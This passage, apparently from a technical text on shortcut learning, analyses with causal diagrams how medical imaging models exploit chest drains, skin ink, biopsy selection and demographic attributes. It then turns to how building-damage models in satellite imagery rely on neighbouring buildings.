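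Before treatment, the probabilities themselves change. The domain node points to the drain, since the mechanism that inserts drains has not yet operated, and the absence of a drain is no longer evidence of health. For a lung finding f, the correct probability is

P*(y∣f, M = 0) ∝ P*(y) P(f∣y, before treatment).

In the invented table, developers can estimate the last factor from the archive, because opacity and drain are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. In real patients they are related, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, and the drain then shrinks it. In an archive, sick patients without drains therefore tend to have small pneumothoraces, and many of those with drains have partly treated ones. To learn what a large untreated pneumothorax looks like, developers need films taken before treatment, labelled with the diagnosis that doctors eventually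 made.

Both populations without drains involve a distribution shift, but they need different handling. A developer should leave the probabilities alone for the archive films and raise them for patients before treatment. The diagram shows the difference: someone selected the archive films by their content, whereas the decision to treat the patients has yet to be made. It also shows why adding more hospitals to the test would not help, because the domain node stands for a stage of care and every hospital's archive mixes the stages.

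The target can't be chosen from the diagram alone, though, and nobody would draw a node for the stage of care without already suspecting that it mattered. In this case, a radiologist came to suspect it by looking at a network's mistakes, but clustering might also have prompted the suspicion. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax films by the network's internal signals, drains appeared on 84% of the films in a group with few errors and 17% of those in a group with many. Experiments are also needed to find out how much any particular model relies on the drain.

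### Building a model for untreated patients

The simplest approach is to leave films with drains out of the data. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did this with films of patients lying down, and both of its systems had AUCs above 0.94. However, this excludes many of the positive cases, and those that remain may be milder.

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, give the best evidence that a model can be trained on films with drains and still work on films without them. They tested a commercial system trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for pneumothorax without tension (pressure that pushes the heart and windpipe aside) was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. They credit the detailed labels, noting that the largest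 drop (to 0.968) was for patients who weren't upright, the only subgroup tested that the training labels had not covered. As they acknowledge, this drop is weak evidence for the labels' effect, because a pneumothorax is harder to see in a patient who is lying down. The system may instead have detected pneumothorax well enough from the lungs that it relied little on the drain. The company that makes the system funded the study, the group without drains had only 65 cases, and the test films came from the same population as the training films.

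*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that ordinary training neglects the lung. In the study, doctors described the models they wanted to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. One doctor warned the agent that drains might act as a shortcut. The NIH films had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on a small public dataset. It then used the detector's output to balance the training data and to penalise the pneumothorax model for encoding drains.

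The partial correlation between the model's output and the drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. More importantly, the model performed better on patients without drains in all five test cohorts than a model built without the doctor's warning. The AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898 on films from Nagoya and from 0.873 to 0.963 on VinDr-CXR, another external collection. Both models were tested on the same films, so the model built without the warning scored lower because it had missed evidence it could have learned, not because its cases were harder.

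The agent also wrote instructions for use, which define the target by stage of care. It recommends the model for emergency triage and for checks after procedures that can puncture a lung, "before any chest drain is inserted", and warns that nobody has validated it for patients who already have one. The model detects only 55% of pneumothoraces in those patients, and even in patients without drains it detects only 68% at the default setting. The agent writes that this setting favours avoiding false alarms, but also that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to choose a different setting.

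Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network as it is and correct its output. In their training data, three quarters of the sick patients had drains and three quarters of the healthy ones didn't, so a film with a drain had nine times the odds of disease of a film without. A standard network learned this difference. When it had to compare sick patients without drains with healthy patients with drains, its AUC was 0.23, meaning that it usually ranked the healthy patient higher. The researchers then rescaled its scores separately for the two groups, as if the disease were equally common in both. For a score r, a group prevalence π and a common reference prevalence π*, the principle is

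new odds = r / (1 − r) × [π* / (1 − π*)] / [π / (1 − π)].

This raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73. The network had therefore kept some information about the lung, and the drain had swamped it.

This rescaling, however, keeps the order of patients within each group, so it cannot improve the ranking of patients before treatment, when nobody has a drain. It can only help by raising scores that were too low because the drain was absent, so that more sick patients cross the alarm threshold. A better ranking requires a network that has learned more about the lung, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

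In an extreme case, every pneumothorax in the training data has a drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) audits a classifier trained on such data. It splits the signals the classifier uses into separate features, then uses an AI model to label each feature, based on highlighted X-rays, as marking either the pneumothorax itself or a drain, a border or the patient's position. Such an audit could help a developer suppress the drain features. The remaining features would still come from treated lungs, since the data contain no untreated pneumothorax.

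### Ink beside a mole

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery, and the ink then appears in photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. It comes at an earlier stage of care than the drain, because it follows a doctor's suspicion and not a confirmed diagnosis:

melanoma → look of the mole → doctor's suspicion → ink → image

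Winkler and colleagues tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) without ink and then with it, and cropped the ink out of the marked images.

| Images of the same lesions | Melanomas found | False alarms | AUC |
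|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

This is stronger evidence of shortcut learning than a comparison of patients with and without drains, who differ in other ways. The researchers set M themselves and left the lesion alone, which is what the do-operator describes. False alarms more than tripled. The AUC fell much less, because ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and so changed their ranking less than their position relative to the threshold. After cropping, the network did better than on images that never had ink, so some of its other errors may have come from the surrounding skin or the framing.

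Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images had ink more often than harmless moles did. If so, the association could hold in any clinic where doctors mark only the lesions that worry them, and the network would do well partly by repeating the doctor's opinion. A doctor who took its output as a second opinion would be counting the same suspicion twice. In a clinic that marks every lesion it photographs, ink doesn't help distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, so the network raises false alarms.

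The researchers recommend keeping ink out of images intended for such a network, which fixes M = 0. That prevents the false alarms caused by ink, but a network that treats ink as a sign of melanoma might also treat its absence as a sign of health. The network missed one melanoma without ink and none with it, which is too few misses to tell whether it does this.

More recent methods look for such artefacts without needing their location in the image in advance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the image regions that influence three models: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute. It groups images in which similar regions appear to act as shortcuts, because an average over the dataset can hide a pattern that occurs in only some images. On five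 datasets, including CheXpert and one of skin lesions, the groups helped identify images with high error rates. Someone still has to name the attribute to be tested, as the doctor did with drains.

### Which moles get a biopsy

A doctor's suspicion also decides which moles receive a reliable label. In Castro and colleagues' skin-lesion example, the label comes from a biopsy, which doctors order only if the mole looks suspicious. A dataset of biopsied moles therefore has a higher proportion of melanomas, and a lower proportion of plainly harmless moles, than a clinic sees. A classifier's false-alarm rate will probably be higher on such a dataset than in the clinic, because the harmless moles in it are the ones that worried a doctor.

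If doctors went by the image alone, P(y∣x) would be the same in the dataset as in the clinic, at least for the kinds of mole that they sometimes biopsy. But doctors also listen to patients, and a mole that has recently changed is more worrying than one that hasn't:

melanoma → recent change → suspicion → biopsy (S)

This path stays open when we condition on the image, so we can no longer recover P(y∣x) from the biopsied moles. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 plain-looking moles, 100 of which have changed recently. Melanoma accounts for 20% of the changed moles and 1% of the others, so 29 of the 1,000 moles (2.9%) are melanomas. Doctors biopsy 90% of the changed moles and 10% of the others, or 90 of each. Among these 180 moles, 10.5% are melanomas, so a classifier trained on them would overstate the risk of a plain-looking mole more than threefold.

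The recovery formula with outside data corrects this, with C recording whether the mole has changed. The biopsies give the right rate within each group, 20% for changed moles and 1% for unchanged ones. If the clinic asks every patient about changes, including those it doesn't biopsy, it can weight these rates by the true shares, 10% and 90%, and recover the overall rate of 2.9% without extra biopsies.

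Filling out the harmless class with moles that a doctor judged benign by eye would mix causal labels with anticausal ones. It would also make ink predictive of melanoma again. Doctors had some suspicion of every biopsied mole, so among those moles ink may be a poor predictor of melanoma. Once the dataset includes moles that nobody thought of removing, ink separates the suspected moles from the unsuspected ones, and all the confirmed melanomas are among the suspected.

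As in the scanner example, weighting can't make up for a missing group. If doctors never biopsy plain-looking moles that haven't changed, the clinic would have to biopsy a sample of them, or follow them long enough to see which ones turn out to be melanomas.

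## Race, sex and age in medical images

A clinic can keep skin markings out of its images by photographing moles before anyone draws on them, but every patient has an age, a sex and a racial identity. Some of these attributes affect who gets a disease, so a model that uses them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Concern about race, sex and age in medical images grew after *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that chest X-ray models were more likely to call sick patients healthy if those patients belonged to under-served groups, such as Black patients. The models received only the X-rays, with no information about who the patients were. One possible explanation was that the models could recognise race from the X-rays themselves.

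### Recognising race from a scan

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. For Black patients, the AUC on chest X-rays was 0.94 to 0.99 within the training dataset and 0.96 to 0.98 on other datasets. Networks that distinguished Black from White patients had an AUC of 0.96 on chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 on outside data) and 0.81 on mammograms.

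The researchers then looked for an explanation.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two alone | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| All of these except breast density, plus sex | Predict race from the combination | 0.65 at most |
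| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the film | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Visible disease | Use only films with no finding | 0.94 |

The low scores in the first four rows mean that these facts carry too little information to explain the networks' accuracy. The high scores in the last two rows mean that the networks didn't need bone density or visible disease. A ninth of the film was usually enough to predict race, so the information wasn't confined to one part of it. Networks could still predict race when trained on films from a single machine or hospital location, or on films filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Cropping and blurring are therefore unlikely to remove the information.

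These tests don't rule out a mixture of ordinary causes, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. A film shows much more about a patient's build than body mass index does. A network they trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases also had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with their other results, although balancing the data may also have left fewer films to learn from.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a different conclusion about ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. They seemed to work by predicting known confounders. For chest X-rays, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam contributes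 a good deal to race prediction. An arrow from race to image in a causal diagram therefore stands for a chain of causes that nobody has fully worked out. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, so the chain may include living conditions and medical care as well as anatomy.

### Encoding an attribute and relying on it

If a network can learn to predict race from medical images, the images contain information about race. A network trained to detect disease might not encode that information, and even if it does, its output might not depend on it.

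Gichoya and colleagues state that their study established no new disparities, but they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. This claim goes beyond their experiments, which measured only what networks could recognise.

Researchers usually test whether a disease network encodes an attribute such as race by freezing the network, replacing its last layer and training the new layer to predict the attribute. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain why a positive result doesn't establish that the network relies on the attribute. Suppose the network reduces each X-ray to two numbers and adds them to get a disease score. A patient with the numbers 3 and 1 gets the same score as a patient with 1 and 3. If the first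 number tends to be larger in one racial group and the second in another, a new layer can predict race by subtracting them, though the difference has no effect on the disease score. Glocker and colleagues compare the method to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, since a negative result would rule out reliance but a positive one wouldn't confirm it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that encode a demographic attribute more strongly are also less fair. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-CXR collection), varying the disease, the attribute, the training method and its settings. They measured how well each model's internal signals predicted the attribute. They also measured its fairness gap, the difference between two groups in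 how often the model missed disease. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that classify films as free of disease or not, 0.71 for race in models that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and 0.59 for sex in models that detect pneumothorax. Yang and colleagues conclude that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts, but note that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

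The correlations are strong, but they compare models that differ in other ways too. The training settings could be a common cause:

encoding ← training settings → fairness gap

A fairness gap also need not come from a shortcut, because a model can rely on age, give correct probabilities and still miss more disease in one age group than in another. Suppose half of older patients and a tenth of younger ones have a disease that looks the same at every age. Among the sick, 50% of films show a definite sign, 40% a doubtful one and 10% none. Among the healthy, the figures are 5%, 25% and 70%. A doubtful sign then means a 62% chance of disease in an older patient and 15% in a younger one. A model that gives these correct probabilities and raises an alarm above 50% misses 10% of the sick older patients and 50% of the sick younger ones.

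### Changing how much a model encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether a network that predicts disease relied on age by varying how much information about age it encoded. They gave the network a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, they either strengthened the signal from this output, so that the part of the network shared by both outputs learned more about age, or reversed it, so that the shared part discarded information about age. They trained 125 versions and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

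The researchers also varied the age difference between patients with and without an effusion. In the original NIH films, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average. The researchers widened the difference to 11 years by leaving out some of the older patients without an effusion and some of the younger patients with one, and they roughly removed it with another selection.

| Task and training data | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
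|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original films | Age | 0.22 (p = 0.02) |
| Effusion, age difference widened | Age | 0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, age difference removed | Age | −0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 (p < 0.001) |
| Acne, in skin images | Age | 0.18 (p = 0.07) |

The best evidence that encoding age differs from relying on it comes from models that encoded age about equally well but were trained on different data. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, performance changed by 47% per decade of patient age in those trained on the widened data and by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data. A developer could therefore have learned little about a model's fairness from how well it encoded age.

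The enlarged-heart result is the clearest sign of reliance on race here, because some versions were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate. The acne result is harder to interpret. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it was considerably less sensitive in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not responsible. But the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and the two results differ mainly in that only the effusion result was statistically significant. They also point out that the test can't measure how much harm a shortcut does.

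### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

These early studies mostly examined networks trained for a particular task. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a leading foundation model for chest X-rays underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients, with larger disparities than radiologists. The model also encoded race far better than radiologists could recognise it, but this doesn't establish that the encoding caused the disparities. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), which studies tissue slides, is more careful and treats recoverable demographic information as a sign of where reliance is possible and worth testing.

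Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six foundation models in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They removed the part of the embedding that a linear formula could use to predict an attribute, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded how much each classifier's AUC fell.

| Attribute removed | How well the embedding encoded it (AUC) | Average fall in AUC for findings |
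|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding in the hospital's patients explained about half of the variation in the falls. A classifier gains little from knowing a patient's sex if the finding is about equally common in men and women.

The original classifiers may have used race or sex even though removing the linearly encoded information reduced accuracy only slightly. Retraining lets a classifier replace the lost information with correlated information, and a more flexible network could still recover sex (0.97) and race (0.91) after the removal. The experiment therefore shows only that the linearly encoded information about race was almost unnecessary for accuracy.

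Kim and colleagues also report an average difference of 0.069 in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups, dozens of times larger than the fall from removing race. Some of that difference is probably noise, because a difference between the highest and lowest of several groups can't be negative, and it grows when some groups are small. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used films from the same Boston hospital and found a median difference of 0.060, when chance alone would produce about 0.046.

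Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each with one alarm threshold for all patients. No classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race, but false-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In the median classifier, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy films in Boston and six at Stanford. The same pattern appeared when an untrained network replaced the foundation model, so it doesn't seem to depend on what a foundation model has learned about race.

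As far as the study could tell, the classifiers ranked patients about equally well within each group, though in Boston it could typically detect only AUC differences above about 0.08. Scores ran higher in some groups than in others, and the study doesn't identify the cause. The example of older and younger patients shows the same pattern of similar ranking but different scores.

It also illustrates how easily a fairness audit can itself suffer from confounding. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the hospitals, 40 classifiers had significant racial differences in AUC, and these disappeared within each hospital. Differences between patients with different kinds of insurance remained within hospitals but disappeared once the researchers compared patients of similar age. Medicare patients are mostly over 60. (The comparisons within age bands were less sensitive, so a real difference could have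 escaped them.)

Glocker and colleagues had found something similar in 2023. At a threshold where their Stanford model wrongly labelled 20% of all patients with a finding as healthy, the rate for Black patients was 23%. When they resampled the test set so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the rate for Black patients fell to 20%. But the model still detected a smaller share of effusions in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%). *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites the earlier research as evidence that racial shortcut learning in single-disease models is minor, if it occurs at all. That seems fair for most of the results, but Brown and colleagues' enlarged-heart model is an exception.

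### Three disparities, each with two interpretations

Suppose a test does establish that a model relies on age or race. Whether this is a fault depends on how the attribute came to be associated with the label. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, analyse this with causal diagrams. They divide the image into X_Z, the features that the patient's condition Z produces, and X_A, the features that carry information about the attribute A. A dataset meets their no-bias criterion if

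P(Y∣X_Z, X_A, S = 1) = P(Y∣X_Z, S = 1).

The criterion is that once the signs of disease are known, the signs of age or race add no information about the label. Tanaka and colleagues' definition of a shortcut requires the same independence in the setting where people use the model. If a dataset violates the criterion, even a perfectly trained model will use the attribute.

A violation requires an open path from the attribute to the condition (a prevalence disparity), to how the condition looks (a presentation disparity) or to the label (an annotation disparity). The path can arise from direct causation or from selection. For each disparity, Jones and colleagues give one example that a model should learn from and one that it shouldn't.

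| Disparity | Path the model should use | Path the model should not use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common at older ages | Racial groups have unequal access to the dermatology clinic that supplied the data |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Patients in different places get an ultrasound scan at different stages of disease |
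| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software labels radiology reports less accurately in one language than in another |

The data alone can't distinguish the two members of a pair. In a hypothetical archive with 1,000 images from each of two groups, 20% of the first group and 50% of the second have the disease. Within each group, a sign is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. A patient with the sign then has a 50% chance of disease in the first group and an 80% chance in the second.

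If the groups are age bands and the disease is Alzheimer's, a doctor would want both figures. But suppose the groups are racial, the disease is skin cancer, and 20% of people with a suspicious mole in each group have it. Members of the second group have difficulty reaching the clinic, so the clinic sees everyone in that group with cancer but only a quarter of those with harmless moles. Its archive will contain the same numbers as in the Alzheimer's example. If access became equal, the right figure for the second group would be 50%, but a model trained on the archive would still give 80%.

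As with other selection on the label, we can't tell from the archive who is missing, but knowing the true prevalence in each group would be enough to correct the probabilities. An unfair presentation disparity is harder to repair, and Jones and colleagues doubt that any general remedy exists apart from collecting better data. For an unfair annotation disparity, they suggest relabelling under one policy.

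### Which paths ought to persist?

Jones and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a path is fair if it would still exist in an imagined unbiased setting where people use the model, and unfair otherwise. This turns a question about fairness into one about transport, in which the imagined setting is the target and a domain node points to whatever would have to change to get there.

The difficulty is that "unbiased" depends on which patients the model is meant to serve. The 80% figure is correct for the patients who now come to the dermatology clinic, and it will still be correct next month if access hasn't improved, so the model passes the ordinary test of transport. To call its use of race a shortcut, we have to choose a different target, a clinic that everyone can reach, because that is the clinic the model ought to serve. We can't derive that choice from a diagram. Jones and colleagues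 accept this and recommend consulting a medical ethicist.

Brown and colleagues avoid having to classify each path by redefining shortcut learning as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. But someone still has to decide what counts as a considerable improvement and which measure of fairness to use. Their definition also depends on performance measured on data that may contain the unfair path. At the dermatology clinic, using race makes a model more accurate on the archive, so the reliance that Jones and colleagues want to prevent might not count as shortcut learning under this definition.

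Brown and colleagues lean towards the view that race, as a social construct, should never influence a diagnosis, and suggest that any use of such an attribute is likely to be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues are less sure, because race can affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and the effect varies between places and periods. A model that ignored race might underestimate the risk for patients whose living conditions had made them ill. They would let whoever deploys the model decide whether it should use race.

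Gichoya and colleagues put more weight on results, recommending that developers check performance by race, sex and age and design models to equalise outcomes. Such checks can expose harm even if nobody knows its cause. But choosing what to equalise raises the same problem. Requiring a model to flag the same share of every group makes sense if the groups' disease rates ought to be equal, as at the dermatology clinic, but not for Alzheimer's disease in 50-year-olds and 80-year-olds.

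A more practical objection is that real datasets rarely contain just one path. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and may also affect who gets a brain scan. Jones and colleagues know of no image-analysis method that can keep a fair path while removing an unfair one.

### Corrected models at new hospitals

Many corrective methods try to remove the attribute from the network's internal signals. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this and other corrections worked well on films from the training hospital. An uncorrected model for detecting enlarged hearts had a fairness gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUC.

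The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared models' fairness where they were trained and elsewhere for 16 combinations of disease and attribute. In five of them, models with smaller fairness gaps where they were trained tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the two gaps were only weakly related. One model trained at Stanford was about equally likely to miss disease in men and women there. In Boston, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

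Across 42 tests on data from outside the source, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps between groups, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the source data. This makes sense if the association between attribute and disease differs between hospitals, since a model that never learned the association can't misapply it elsewhere. The result doesn't justify removing age from a model for Alzheimer's disease. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing such information has fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Any benefit has to come from a difference between source and target, so a developer who tests only on source data can't expect to see it.

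Equalising error rates can also make probabilities less reliable. Among Yang and colleagues' models for identifying disease-free films, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their probabilities matched the true rates. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's alarm threshold before retraining. In the example of older and younger patients, a lower threshold for the young would equalise the missed cases without changing any probabilities. It would also raise the same alarm for a younger patient with a 15% chance of disease as for an older one with a 62% chance.

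## Building damage seen from satellites

Unlike a network that predicts a patient's age from that patient's own X-ray, a model that grades building damage in satellite images can also use the surrounding buildings. Disasters often damage whole streets at once, so the state of a building's neighbours usually indicates its own, but it is a poor guide when a single house has collapsed in an intact street. In *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how much current models depend on neighbouring buildings.

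Most of these models are trained on the same benchmark, *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), which pairs satellite images from before and after 19 disasters, including earthquakes, fires, floods and hurricanes. Annotators outlined the buildings in the earlier image and graded each one in the later image as undamaged, slightly damaged, badly damaged or destroyed.

Guo and colleagues compared each building in the xBD test set with its neighbours, meaning all buildings within 64 pixels (about 30 metres). Of the 53,850 buildings, 80% have the same damage level as at least three quarters of their neighbours. Only 3.6% clearly disagree with their surroundings:

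- 704 are damaged, but fewer than a quarter of their neighbours are.
- 544 are intact, but at least three quarters of their neighbours are damaged.
- 694 are damaged and have damaged neighbours, but few at the same level.

A model could misjudge all 1,942 of these buildings and lose less than four points of accuracy.

The nine models that Guo and colleagues tested correctly classified about 94% to 96% of the buildings whose condition matched that of their neighbours. On isolated buildings, whose condition differed from that of their neighbours, the models missed between a third and a half of the damaged ones and called 22% to 43% of the intact ones damaged. This weakness wasn't visible in the usual summary score. The winner of xView2, the competition built around xBD, had the highest overall score of the nine but came fifth on isolated buildings.

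### Moving a building

Isolated damage may be harder to see, so these error rates alone don't show that the models rely on the neighbours. Guo and colleagues therefore changed buildings' surroundings while leaving the buildings' own pixels unchanged. They cut buildings out of their images, with a four-pixel rim, and pasted them onto vacant ground in other images. They moved 500 damaged buildings to places where all the neighbours were intact, and 500 intact buildings to places where all the neighbours were badly damaged or destroyed.

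They report the outcome for seven of the nine models, leaving out floods. These models classified 73% to 87% of the moved intact buildings as damaged, but only 11% to 23% of the moved damaged buildings.

Pasting a building into a new scene can make the image unnatural. The roof may not suit the street, the shadow may fall the wrong way, and a model may make errors because its training included nothing similar. But if pasting made models predict damage everywhere, they would have classified the moved damaged buildings correctly too. Instead, the errors ran in opposite directions, each time towards the condition of the new neighbours. Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the building and its rim. It labelled 90% to 91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged and only 4% to 5% of the moved intact ones, so the pasted pixels still held enough evidence for a correct answer.

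The test exaggerates how often such errors happen. Models called at most 43% of real isolated intact buildings damaged, about half the rate for moved ones. One reason may be that real surroundings are less extreme, since up to a quarter of an isolated building's neighbours can share its condition. The pasting may also contribute. Moving buildings between neighbourhoods of the same kind would measure its effect, because any change in the output would then come from the move.

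The neighbourhood is only part of the problem, because even the building-only classifier missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings. That is six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings among other destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is rare in the training data and may look different from the rubble left by widespread destruction.

### Hazard intensity as a common cause

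Neighbouring buildings experience similar shaking, wind or heat, which gives this diagram:

building's damage ← hazard intensity → neighbours' damage → surroundings in the image

The building's damage also affects its own pixels. Nobody records the hazard intensity at each house, so the path stays open and the surroundings provide real information about the building. A model that estimates P(y∣x) correctly for xBD should use them. Outside floods, however, they add little to overall accuracy. There, the building-only classifier's macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights each damage level equally, was only about 0.01 lower than that of a classifier also given the surroundings.

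The more tightly damage clusters, the more weight a building's surroundings deserve. In xBD's non-flood events, 10% of damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% (75 of 176) in İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the February 2023 earthquakes.

Suppose that one building in ten is damaged, and that a particular roof's appearance multiplies the odds of damage by 40. Based on the roof alone, the probability of damage is 82%. Suppose also that 95% of intact buildings have mostly intact surroundings, and that roof and surroundings are independent given whether the building is damaged. If this building's surroundings are mostly intact, the probability falls to 32% with the xBD figure and 67% with the İslahiye one. The same image should therefore be classified as intact in xBD and damaged in İslahiye, and a model that learned the weight from xBD would fail to flag the building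 in İslahiye.

We can't tell from the two percentages where the domain node belongs. It could point to the building's damage, if construction quality varies more from house to house in İslahiye. But damage was also rarer there, affecting 7% of buildings compared with about 24% across xBD, and rarer damage alone makes intact surroundings more common.

Selection may account for part of the gap as well. Gupta and colleagues reviewed the available images by hand and annotated the areas where they found damage, with a small margin around them. A reviewer could easily overlook one collapsed house in an intact district. If that happened often, entry into xBD depended on the neighbours as well as the building:

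building's damage → S ← neighbours' damage

The 10% figure would then understate isolated damage even in the disasters that xBD covers. Grading every building in a few randomly chosen areas would correct it.

### When the surroundings are part of the label

Floods require a different analysis because of how xBD defines damage. On its scale, "water surrounding structure" counts as minor damage, a building surrounded by water or mud has major damage, and one that water or mud covers even partly is destroyed. The annotator grades the water as well as the walls:

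flood → water around the building → label

Castro and colleagues ask whether editing an image before anyone labels it would change the label. In flood images, removing the water could change the label, so the surroundings are among the label's causes. Accordingly, the building-only classifier lost about 0.09 in macro-F1 on floods, nine times its loss on other disasters.

The water is legitimate evidence as long as the target uses the same scale. If the label changed, the water could become a shortcut feature even though the images stayed the same. An engineer who wants to know which flooded houses are structurally unsound needs a different label, because some houses standing in water are sound. A definition of shortcuts based only on which parts of an image a model uses would not distinguish the two cases. The target therefore has to specify a labelling rule as well as a population.

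Context enters the labels for other disasters besides floods. The xBD scale also counts a volcanic flow near a building as damage, and Gupta and colleagues note that analysts regularly use fire, smoke and water to judge buildings. Another scheme, used in emergency mapping, has a "possibly damaged" class. Annotators may assign it because of nearby debris or a damaged building in the neighbourhood, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026).

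For the moving test, Guo and colleagues assume that a building keeps its label when it is moved to a new scene. Its physical condition stays the same, but an annotator who saw it in the new scene might grade it differently. If annotators were partly guided by neighbouring buildings when they labelled the training data, some of the models' reliance on surroundings accurately reproduces human practice. Asking annotators to grade a sample of moved buildings would show how much.

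### Adding evidence from the building

Guo and colleagues' remedy leaves the existing model unchanged and adds two small classifiers. One is the building-only classifier, and the other also uses the surroundings. In half of the second classifier's training examples, the researchers replaced the surroundings with those of another building from the same disaster and kept the original label. They also oversampled buildings whose labels differ from their neighbours' by a factor of five.

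For each damage level c, the method multiplies the three probabilities and chooses the level with the largest product:

score(c) = p_existing(c) × p_building(c) × p_swapped(c)

In a simplified case with two levels, damaged and intact, suppose the existing model gives a building in an intact street a 10% chance of being damaged, the building-only classifier 98% and the third 80%. The product is 0.078 for damaged and 0.004 for intact, so the building-only classifier's high confidence outweighs the existing model's low estimate. Multiplication counts the building's own pixels up to three times, so the result is useful as a label but not as a probability. For floods, the method uses the existing model alone.

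| Measure | Existing models | With the two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Real isolated damaged buildings detected | 50–68% | 59–66% |
| Real isolated intact buildings called intact | 57–78% | 68–80% |
| Moved damaged buildings called damaged | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Moved intact buildings called damaged | 73–87% | 27–44% |

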